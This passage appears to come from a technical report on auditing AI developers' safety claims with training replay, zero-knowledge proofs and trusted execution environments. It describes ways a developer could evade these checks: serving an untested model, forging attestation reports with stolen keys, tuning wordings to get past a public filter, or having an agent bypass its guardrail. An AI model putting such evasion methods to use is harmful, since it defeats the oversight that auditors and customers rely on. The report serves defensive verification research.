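The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. Suppose a cheater finds a change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint and the optimizer's data intact. The replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight, so the guaranteed chance of catching the change is the share of weights that changed. If the cheater changes 1% of the weights at one step, and the program replays 1% of the steps, that chance is 1 in 10,000. But when Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its fingerprint, the check caught every attempt they report.

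A bigger concern for a safety attestation is that the program contains the secret keys that sign the record and runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or modify, and assume that the developer can't alter it, copy its functions or imitate it. Their formal proof relies on a stronger cryptographic link, which they drop from the practical version to make it faster. Obfuscation may be enough for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but it is a weak basis for trusting a company that has skilled engineers and a lot of money at stake.

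The method also doesn't verify the starting weights, so for clause (a) the auditor would need separate evidence about the model that Alder began with.

### Auditing a model the client cannot see

In March 2026, Jin and colleagues took a different approach for clients that pay a provider to fine-tune a proprietary model. The client can't see the weights, so the re-run takes place on the provider's premises, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can sign a report of which code it ran. The client chooses what to check and receives only the result.

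A TEE usually doesn't have enough memory for a whole large model, but it can hold one of the blocks of layers and steps described earlier. To re-run a block, the TEE needs the block's weights and optimizer data, the signals from the layers before it, and the gradients from the layers after it. The provider stores these during training and sends their hashes to the client.

Recording this made fine-tuning 18% to 36% slower for an 8-billion-parameter model and 11% to 28% slower for a 14-billion-parameter one. The TEE took 76 seconds to check one of the largest blocks (four layers by 16 steps) for the smaller model and 122 seconds for the larger. Storage may be the bigger burden. The smaller model needed at least 131 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples, so at that rate 10,000 steps with 32 examples each would need about 20 terabytes.

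Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks gives a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skips half the steps. But even checking half the blocks gives only a 50% chance of catching a provider that tampers directly with 10% of the weights at a single step.

Their system allows for rounding differences, so they also tested whether an attacker could hide changes within that tolerance. Successful attacks on the weights needed changes far larger than the rounding error. But when they checked a model's answers instead of its training, the rounding error in a common 16-bit number format was sometimes as large as the change an attacker would need, so they recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers.

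The four systems differ most in where the re-run takes place:

| System | Where the re-run takes place | Largest model tested | Extra training time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | Verifier's machine | 500,000 parameters | Not measured separately | Access to sampled weights and to the data |
| *ReplayAudit* | Auditor's machine, with matching chips | 14 billion | 13–50% (7 billion parameters) | Access to sampled weights and data |
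| Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Developer's machine | 2 billion | Up to 19% | Trust in an obfuscated program |
| Fine-tuning audit (Jin and colleagues) | TEE on the provider's premises | 14 billion | 11–36% (language models) | Trust in the TEE |

The last design is probably the most realistic for Alder, because an outside auditor can check the fine-tuning without receiving the weights. If the auditor can work inside the company on suitable chips, *ReplayAudit* avoids the need for both the TEE and the tolerance.

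### How far this is from frontier training

The largest complete training run in these tests was small by frontier standards. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training Donaghy and colleagues' model took about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 80 times as many. Each full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up about 10 terabytes in the same formats. Donaghy and colleagues kept their arithmetic reproducible across 48 chips, but the largest clusters have many thousands.

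The auditor also needs machines that can run the model. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this burden. The auditor picks a segment of the training run and asks the developer to re-run it on the developer's own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The auditor then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and they repeat the process until a segment is small enough for the auditor to re-run.

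Clause (a) is easier to check than a claim about a frontier model's entire training, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power. The tests on 8- and 14-billion-parameter models are already close to what an auditor would need for a small commercial model.

Reinforcement learning, which developers also use for safety training, is harder to check. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data doesn't exist until the model writes it, so Alder can't commit to its order in advance. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning.

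An auditor could accept the recorded answers and scores and re-run only the weight updates, but then Alder could invent the scores. To check the answers and scores too, the auditor would have to regenerate some answers from the saved weights and random numbers, then grade them again. That should be possible if the grader is a fixed program. It becomes difficult if the model was using live websites, and a human grader might not give the same score twice.

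*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, with a hash-chained log of both the weight updates and the events in two simulated environments. The replay checks don't certify the original training process or show that the logging program recorded what actually happened.

### When every segment matches

If the auditor re-runs 29 of Alder's segments and all match, that is good evidence that Alder did most of the training it declared. It doesn't show that the training made the model safe, since a re-run of a bad method on bad data will match just as well. *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes harmful data that the developer has openly committed to, and it doesn't treat a successful audit as evidence of the finished model's quality.

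Alder may also have trained the model 20 times and submitted the run that did best on the hazard test. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer chooses one of the numbers used to generate the random seed so that it can repeat experiments. SciCheck records every run submitted for checking, but not the earlier experiments. Auditors would need the kind of compulsory registration described earlier to learn about the other 19 runs.

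Still, knowing the real training data helps an auditor decide what to test. If the verified dataset contains thousands of refusals about nerve agents and none about dangerous viruses, the auditor should first test how the model responds to requests about those viruses.

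## Zero-knowledge proofs about private models

An auditor needs either Alder's weights or a sealed processor that can hold them to re-run its training, but needs neither to check a zero-knowledge proof. Alder does a calculation on its secret weights and produces a file, typically a few megabytes long. Anyone can use the file to check that Alder did the calculation correctly, without learning anything else about the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report published by FAR.AI, presents this as an alternative to sealed hardware, which requires trust in the chip's designer and manufacturer. However, producing a proof can take thousands of times as long as the calculation itself. Proofs of test scores are already close to practical for small models, but proofs of frontier training exist only as a design.

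### Checking a product at a random point

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose Alder multiplies *A* by *B* and claims that the result is *C*:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *C* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The verifier could redo the multiplication, but there is a quicker way:

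1. Pick a random number *r*, say 10.
2. Squeeze the two columns of *B* into one by adding *r* times the second column to the first. This gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87.
3. Do the same to *C*, which gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543.
4. Multiply *A* by the squeezed *B*. The first row gives 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and the second gives 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543, so *C* passes.

If Alder had claimed 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given 553 and the check would have failed. A wrong row can pass for at most one value of *r*, so if the verifier draws *r* from a million possibilities, a false product has at most a one in a million chance of passing. But if Alder knows in advance that *r* will be 10, it can claim that the second row is 53, 49, which also gives 543.

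With more columns, the verifier multiplies them by 1, *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on. For *n* columns, a wrong row passes the check for at most *n* − 1 values of *r*. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime, which keeps the numbers from growing and leaves an enormous range of values for *r*. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on proving fine-tuning, uses about 2<sup>254</sup> possible values.

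The check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the product takes about 50 million.

### Hiding the weights

In the toy example, the verifier sees every entry of *B*, which in a real model would contain the weights. To avoid this, Alder treats the entries of each matrix as values of a polynomial and commits to the polynomial. Alder can later prove the polynomial's value at one random point without revealing the matrix.

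The verifier now needs to connect one value of *C* with the hidden *A* and *B*. For matrices of this size, that value is a sum of 4,096 products. A procedure called *sumcheck* reduces the sum to a single product in 12 rounds. In each round, Alder sends a short polynomial. The verifier checks that it agrees with the previous round and replies with a random number, and the number of terms halves. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of *A* and one of *B*, and checks both against the commitments. Plain sumcheck leaks a few values, so zero-knowledge versions hide those too.

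Some operations in a model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. For these, the two sides agree on a public table of correct input–output pairs, and Alder proves that every pair it used is in the table. It then links the layers by proving that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

The verifier doesn't have to be online, because Alder can derive each "random" number by hashing everything it has committed to so far. Since changing a commitment changes the hash, Alder can't choose the number and then fit its answers to it. Anyone can check the finished proof later.

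### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, sort existing systems by what their proofs certify. For Alder, three kinds of statement matter:

| Statement | Relevant clause | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This output came from the committed model | (c), one answer at a time | How Alder trained the model, and what other users receive |
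| This training run followed the declared procedure | (a) | Whether the training made the model safe |
| This committed model reaches a given score | (b) | How the model came to reach it, and how it does on other tests |

Researchers have worked on the first statement the longest. According to Xia and colleagues, the zkLLM system takes just under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. DeepProve, which proves whole generated answers, handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on models with at most 270 million parameters. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip, which would be fast enough for some live services.

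A proof of one output gives a customer good evidence about that output. It is less useful for a claim about 1,000 test results, because Alder could train a model on the test tasks and then prove 1,000 genuine outputs from it.

### Committing to the model before seeing the test

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October, address this by controlling the order of events. Applied to Alder, their protocol works like this:

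1. The auditor fixes the measure, such as the model's average loss on a set of refusals, and the range of scores that it will accept.
2. Alder writes the model's architecture and the measure as a fixed set of equations, and commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test items and send them to Alder.
4. Alder runs the committed model on the items. It commits to the score and to the values that pass between layers.
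5. Alder works back from the last layer to the first, proving that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The auditor checks that the layers join up, that the commitments match, and that the score is in the accepted range.

Alder can't train on the items, because it doesn't see them until the weights are fixed. It also can't swap in a safer model at step 4. Liang and colleagues calculate security of about 127 bits for their smaller models, so Alder's chance of proving a false score would be negligible. The auditor still needs new items for every audit, and must stop Alder from committing to ten slightly different models and keeping the best result.

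The cost doesn't depend on how long Alder trained the model, because the proof covers only a run of the finished model. For a text of 512 tokens on one Nvidia A100 chip, Liang and colleagues report these times:

| Model size | Committing to the weights (once per model) | Proving | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 138–206 seconds | 41–59 seconds | under half a second |
| 13 billion parameters | about half an hour | 131 seconds | under half a second |

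Liang and colleagues produced these figures by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers arranged in the shapes of real models, and adding up the results. They estimated some of the values from fitted curves and did not time a complete audit. A deployed system would also have to load the real weights and run all the parts together, and would probably be slower.

Even so, auditing a small model seems practical. If each of Alder's 1,000 hazard tasks were a 512-token text, proving them one after another would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and about 36 hours for the 13-billion-parameter one. Alder could divide the work among several chips.

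A bigger obstacle for clause (b) is that Alder has to be able to write the measure as equations. For a safety check, Liang and colleagues suggest the model's loss on refusals, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to refusing the request. Clause (b) instead counts how often the model helped. A model might give the standard refusal a high probability and still comply one time in twenty. To prove clause (b) as written, Alder would have to prove how the model produced each answer, token by token, and also prove the grading.

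The protocol can also provide indirect evidence about training. Alder could commit to both the model from before safety fine-tuning and the finished model, then prove that the finished model does better on refusal tests the auditor has just chosen. In published results that Liang and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A difference that large is easy to detect. A similar difference between Alder's two models would show that something had improved the model, but not that Alder ran 10,000 steps on the named dataset.

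### Proving the training itself

A proof of training has to cover much more, because every step also includes a backward pass, which calculates the gradient, and an update of the weights. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, Kaizen, a system from 2024, took 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove one step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days, and this network is less than a hundredth the size of a small language model.

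Later systems reduced the work by proving only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and, for each layer it adapts, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to that layer's weights. The proof still has to run through the whole model, but training updates far fewer weights.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what clause (a) needs. Its proof shows that a released model came from a public starting model, through a declared training program, on data that the developer had committed to. The developer can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as a limit on data from one source. Proving a step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The software combines all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check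 in under 200 milliseconds. But Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is hard to say how these times would apply to Alder.

Liao and colleagues tested their system, which they now call VeriLoRA, on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one training step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds, and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues, whose team includes one of VeriLoRA's designers, measured it again in November 2026. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token example, the proof took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the training step itself. Verification took 12 to 47 seconds in Xia and colleagues' tests, compared with under 4 seconds in the original paper.

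Suppose Alder trains on 32 examples per step and proving time rises in proportion to the number of examples. At 253 seconds per example, proving all 10,000 steps would take one chip more than two and a half years. Alder could instead commit to every step during training and prove only those the auditor draws afterwards. Proving 299 steps, enough for a 95% chance of exposing a run in which 1% of the steps are false, would take four weeks on one chip or about a day on 28. Xia and colleagues recommend research on this approach, which they call "commit first, prove later".

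These proofs hide the data and the weights, but usually not the method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure is part of what the verifier checks, so it becomes public even though companies often treat it as a trade secret.

For reinforcement learning, the auditor also needs to know that Alder didn't invent the scores. In many systems, the scores come from a reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a given score came from a committed reward model. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each proof took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

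They also found that a generic proof of a model's output still passed when they changed details such as which request a score belonged to, because those details weren't part of the statement being proved. Their own system rejected all six kinds of substitution they tried. However, its proof starts from numbers that represent the text, so it doesn't show that Alder converted the original text into those numbers correctly. It also doesn't show that the reward model is any good, since Alder could produce a valid proof even if the model gave high marks to polite instructions for making nerve agents.

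### The proof covers a rounded copy

AI chips work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The proof systems described so far work with whole numbers. Alder would therefore scale and round its weights, and prove statements about the rounded copy while customers used the original.

The two usually behave alike. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, rounding and other simplifications raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%. The rounded reward models in *VRMaaS* agreed with the originals on which of two answers was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases. Differences of this size could matter for Alder, which is six failures from breaking its limit. If rounding changed the result on 1% of the 1,000 tasks, ten results would change.

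Alder could close the gap by serving the rounded model. Xia and colleagues suggest running models in a whole-number format from the start, which would also reduce the computation needed for proofs. They cite work in which 12-bit whole numbers closely preserved the output of small language models. Whether the format would be accurate enough for training is an open question.

A correct proof can also mislead a customer about the model's size. Xia and colleagues describe how a provider could keep the advertised architecture and number of parameters but choose weights that make most of the model do nothing. The proof would verify, but the customer would in effect be using a much smaller model. An auditor could catch this with a demanding test of the committed model.

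Software errors are another risk, since a program may leave out a check even when the mathematics behind it is sound. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still verified after they altered the weights. Before relying on any of these systems, an auditor should test whether it accepts false claims.

### Can proofs reach frontier training?

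*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that earlier systems are too slow because they try to prove everything. In its design, the developer commits to its training specification, data and starting weights in advance. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step, and a device on the network records what groups of chips send one another. The auditor later picks a step and some entries at random, and the developer re-runs the step and proves that those entries are correct.

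The proof would cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, so there would be no rounded copy. It would also keep the training specification private. But the random-point check no longer works, because it adds the numbers in a different order from the chip and so may round differently. The auditor has to sample individual entries instead. With 4,605 entries, the auditor would almost certainly detect a change that affects 1% of a matrix, but would detect one that affects 0.01% only about 37% of the time.

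Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of that comes from making the chips' arithmetic repeatable, which they estimate from a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. Producing the proofs costs extra. They estimate that proving one sampled step would involve 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> elementary equations, which would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours at the speed they assume. That is affordable if the auditor samples only a few steps of a $100 million run.

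They expect a working proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done. Their target is a model with just a million parameters, and they acknowledge that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many frontier models do.

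The slowdowns Xia and colleagues measured don't refute this plan, because they come from proving every operation in a step, and sampling avoids most of that work. Their other results are a reason to doubt the schedule. They made four engineering changes to zkLLM that should have sped it up, but total proving time only went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0, because losses in one place offset gains in another. They also reviewed 20 hardware designs for speeding up proofs, of which only three had been tried on machine learning, all on image networks.

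The word "possible" in the title therefore rests on an argument and a set of cost estimates. The argument is reasonable, but the 36-month figure deserves little weight until someone completes the million-parameter test. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

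### When the answer comes from a person or a laboratory

All the proofs so far concern calculations that a computer can do alone. Some safety claims depend on something else, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (October 2026) that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such claims.

One of their examples is a company that has designed a drug and wants to convince a partner that the molecule passes every laboratory test, without revealing the molecule. A simplified version of their argument goes like this:

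1. Imagine a huge table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The results are random, and only the laboratory can look them up. The company claims to know a row in which every result is a pass.
2. A cheating company picks any row. It runs the honest company's software, but feeds it false laboratory results in which that row is all passes.
3. If the partner never asks the laboratory about that row, everything it sees is exactly what it would see if the claim were true. It accepts, and the cheat succeeds.
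4. To avoid being fooled, the partner must ask about that row. But to do so it has to know which molecule to ask about, so the secret is out.

Giving the partner more time doesn't help, nor does adding a second AI system to argue against the first. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs of particular claims that depend on outside answers, and it doesn't affect ordinary calculations such as those in zkLLMPoT.

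The laboratory can solve this problem by signing each answer together with its question. The company can then prove that it holds a set of validly signed answers that support its claim, while keeping the questions, the answers and the molecule secret. The partner can check the proof without asking the laboratory anything. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every such claim under standard cryptographic assumptions. But the laboratory sees the questions, and everyone must trust it to sign only genuine answers and keep its key safe.

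This could be useful for clause (b) if people grade the hazard test. Graders would sign the grade they give each answer, and Alder would prove that exactly 14 of the 1,000 signed grades are failures. The public could check the count without seeing any instructions for making nerve agents. Alder can still pressure graders it employs, so the auditor should choose them.

Clause (d) is harder because no calculation can establish that the release board saw the results before it approved the release. Each member could sign a dated statement containing the hash of the results, and Alder could prove that a majority had signed before the launch without publishing the minutes or the names. An outside timestamp would stop members from backdating their statements. But the proof would still verify if an assistant held all the keys and signed for the members, or if the members signed without opening the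 file.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make the same point about software that fetches data from the web. Such software can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate. For clause (d), the only possible signers are the people whose conduct is in question. The proof would keep the board's discussions private, but an auditor who doubts the members' word would still have to interview them and find out when each member opened the file.

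## Proving which model was tested and which is served

The failure rate in clause (b) is useful to Alder's customers only if clause (c) is also true. If Alder tests one model and deploys another, or deploys the same model with a looser filter, even a genuine test result doesn't describe the product customers use. Matching hashes don't prove that the tested and deployed models are the same if Alder computes both hashes. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from a committed model, but is still too slow for most live services. Faster methods either rely on sealed hardware to report what it ran, or check the answers and the calculations behind them for signs of substitution.

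### How hardware attestation works

A TEE, the sealed processor area from the fine-tuning audit described earlier, is meant to stop even the operator of a machine from reading or changing what runs inside it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Suppose Alder rents a machine with a TEE and wants to use its signed reports to convince a customer that it serves the tested model behind the tested filter:

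1. *Publication.* Alder writes a program that loads the model and passes every request and answer through the filter. The auditor reviews the source code, compiles it and publishes the hash of the result. The auditor also publishes the hashes of the tested weights and filter.
2. *Measured start-up.* As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. It combines each new hash with the previous total, as in a hash chain, so changing any piece changes the final value. Engineers call this value the measurement.
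3. *Loading.* The program receives the weights and the filter in encrypted form, decrypts them inside the TEE and hashes them.
4. *Signing.* The customer sends a fresh random number, which prevents Alder from reusing an old report. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the two hashes and the random number, using a key that should never leave it.
5. *Comparison.* The customer checks the report against the published values.

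Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains what the last step can involve for Intel's chips. The verifier establishes that the chip is genuine by following a chain of certificates from the signature back to Intel. It then checks that the chip's security components are recent enough, that the measurement is the expected one, and that the additional data in the report is correct.

If an engineer loosens the filter in April, its hash changes and the comparison fails. But each report covers only one machine, so Alder could keep one machine with the original filter for customers who check and run the loosened filter on a hundred others for everyone else. To keep those other machines from handling a request from a customer who checks, the program creates a key pair inside the TEE and puts the public key in the report. The customer encrypts the request with that key, so only the program described in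 the report can read it.

The same approach can cover training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) demonstrated this with a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that most servers already have. Their system, AICert, measures the software on the machine and ties the training code and data to the finished weights. That would give an auditor evidence for clause (a) without re-running any steps. However, the demonstration covered only fine-tuning and required Microsoft's Azure cloud and publicly available data. No third party had audited AICert, and it couldn't detect poisoned data.

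### Running the safety test inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links a test result to the model a customer later uses. It has three steps:

1. *Prepare.* If the model is too big for the TEE, the developer loads it into one that can hold it and produces a smaller copy with rounded weights. The TEE signs a statement that the small copy came from the original. Developers can skip this step if the model already fits.
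2. *Audit.* The developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and tasks. The TEE runs the test and publishes the overall result in a public log, with a signed report that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. *Use.* Another TEE fetches those reports and loads the developer's model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. It then answers customers' requests and signs each answer.

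Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for the design:

| Goal | What it would mean for Alder |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed report contains hashes of the weights and of the code that runs them |
| Audit verifiability | The result comes from an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The auditor never sees the weights, and Alder never sees the tasks, so it can't train on them |
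| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes and rebuild the program from published instructions |
| Statelessness | Each session starts with empty memory, so no user's text remains for the next |
| Output verifiability | Each answer carries a signed link to the model and its test result |

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions; XSum, which asks for summaries of documents; and ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, including attempts to provoke toxic answers. They compared the TEE with an ordinary processor and with a graphics chip running the model at 16 bits:

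| | TEE | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Based on the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip and was 110 times slower. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

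This is affordable for a test. If each of Alder's 1,000 hazard tasks produced a 256-token answer, running them in the TEE would take about 39 hours and cost $15, compared with 21 minutes and 31 cents on the graphics chip. Running a live service this way would be impractical, because a customer would wait over two minutes for each answer. A practical service needs a TEE that includes graphics chips, which Nvidia's H100 supports. Schnabl and colleagues expect such a TEE to cut the overhead to about five times. When they wrote, however, a protected model could not be spread across several graphics chips, as large models require.

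The preparation step also weakens the link that clause (c) requires, because it lets a developer test the rounded copy and serve the original on the grounds that one closely approximates the other. Their MMLU scores differ by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of rounding and partly because the two setups handled different lengths of text. Alder can avoid this problem by serving the version it tested, as with the rounded copies in zero-knowledge proofs.

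### Proving that a filter ran

Many companies build products on a model they access over the internet, so they can't load its weights into a TEE. They can still prove that they used a particular filter. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues designed a system for this. It is intended for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as web search.

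A public program containing an open-source filter starts inside the TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads its private agent as secret data, and the program passes the agent's requests and answers through the filter. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. A user who checks the report knows that the program ran this exact filter before returning the answer, but learns nothing about the agent's private instructions.

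Jin, Duan and colleagues tried it on an open-source agent called OpenClaw, also on Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the filter's code 10 times, a byte of the signed report 100 times and the text of the answer 100 times, and the user's check detected every change. Running the filter and generating answers took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE. Producing a report added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one (18.5 times as much) because the whole filter program has to fit in memory. A company like Alder would hardly notice the extra cost, though a hobbyist might object to it.

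Jin, Duan and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising such a proof as proof of safety, partly because filters make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two filters in the experiments, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A proof would still verify for every unsafe answer that the filter let through. The filter's code also has to be public, so a malicious developer can test wordings against it until some get past. The private agent might also run commands inside the TEE that bypass the filter, so the researchers suggest restricting the agent to text instructions.

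The experiments also used outside models, including GPT-5.1, so the signed reports covered the filter and the calls to those models but not the models themselves. To support clause (c), Alder would have to put its own model and filter in the same measured program.

### Whom the verifier still has to trust

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust Alder, but the verifier now has to trust the chip's maker, the people with access to the machine, and whoever reviewed the code.

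The hardware maker's certificate is the only reason to believe that a report came from a real TEE. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs the cloud and signs the reports, so a dishonest Amazon could certify anything. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose which report to believe. This makes the result harder to fake but the weights easier to steal, because a thief has to break only one of the systems.

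Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to protect against an attacker with physical access to the machine. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs, argues that Nitro has no memory encryption and offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. If so, the physical security of both prototypes depends on Amazon's guards and staff.

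A matching measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program works correctly. For example, in the published pseudocode for Attestable Audits, the data that the TEE signs in the audit step includes the hashes of the model and the test but not the result. If a programmer copied this exactly, Alder could attach any score it liked to a genuine report. The paper's description of the step does include the result, so the omission is probably a mistake, but a reviewer has to catch it. Reviewers can't always see the source code. According to the Ritual employee's post, Google publishes its start-up software for TEEs only in compiled form, so customers can confirm that they have the right file but can't easily tell what it does.

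### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server chips that requires physical access to the machine. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can extract secret keys, including the ones that sign attestation reports, and use them to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's graphics chips. An AI program could then run without TEE protection, with attestation reports that falsely indicate it is protected. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to the Ritual employee's post, and the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements that still passed Intel's check at the highest trust level.

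The chipmakers replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position the company took on earlier attacks against older chips. But SecurityWeek reports that the researchers behind one of those earlier attacks listed several groups who might get physical access: rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and anyone who could tamper with parts during manufacture or shipping.

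Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes a flaw that let a malicious cloud company forge reports from AMD chips by altering start-up software it controlled.

Chipmakers can repair many such flaws with updates. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how Intel issues new versions of its trusted components and how a verifier can then use attestation to check that a machine has them. In December 2025, AMD also issued fixes for a different physical attack, even though it considered that attack out of scope too (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists the affected chips). But according to the Ritual employee's post, no update can remove the weakness behind TEE.fail from existing chips.

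Newer work therefore tries to establish who has custody of a machine. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) notes that a report from an Intel TEE doesn't identify the machine's operator. It proposes that a cloud company or other owner sign a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, which the verifier would match to the identifier in the report. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its operator says it is. When the Ritual employee described Proof of Cloud, it was still at an early stage, and Intel had not yet released the tools for ownership statements.

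### When the developer owns the building

TEEs became popular because they protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. When they are used to verify a safety attestation, however, the customer needs protection from Alder, which also has physical access to the machine if it runs the model in its own data centre.

An attacker at a large cloud company's site would have to get past guards and locks, and probably involve several people who might talk. Alder's managers can bring a technician into their own building and take as long as they like. They also need to succeed only once, because with the signing key from one genuine chip they could produce reports for any model, on any number of machines, unless the verifier accepts reports only from a fixed list of machines.

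Alder could make its reports more convincing by renting machines from a cloud company in which it has no stake. An ownership statement would let the verifier reject any machine that belongs to Alder. But the software that Bronk and colleagues describe gives such statements a default lifetime of five years. If the cloud company sold a machine to Alder after two years, the statement could name the wrong owner for another three. Verifiers should insist on much shorter lifetimes.

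Running the same job with two unrelated cloud companies, on different makers' chips, would provide even stronger evidence, since Alder would have to corrupt both companies to fake matching results. This is realistic for the hazard test, which takes hours, but much less so for the service, which may need thousands of chips all year. So hardware can provide good evidence of which model was tested, but the evidence of which model customers receive is weaker if it comes from Alder's own building. Auditors could put locks, seals and cameras on Alder's machines, but someone would have to monitor them.

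### Comparing answers

An auditor can also look for a substitution from outside by sending the same prompts to the tested system and the public service and comparing the answers. This needs no special hardware on the public side, but the auditor must have access to the tested system or a large set of its answers. A language model's output is partly random, so even identical copies will give different answers, and the auditor has to compare the answers statistically.

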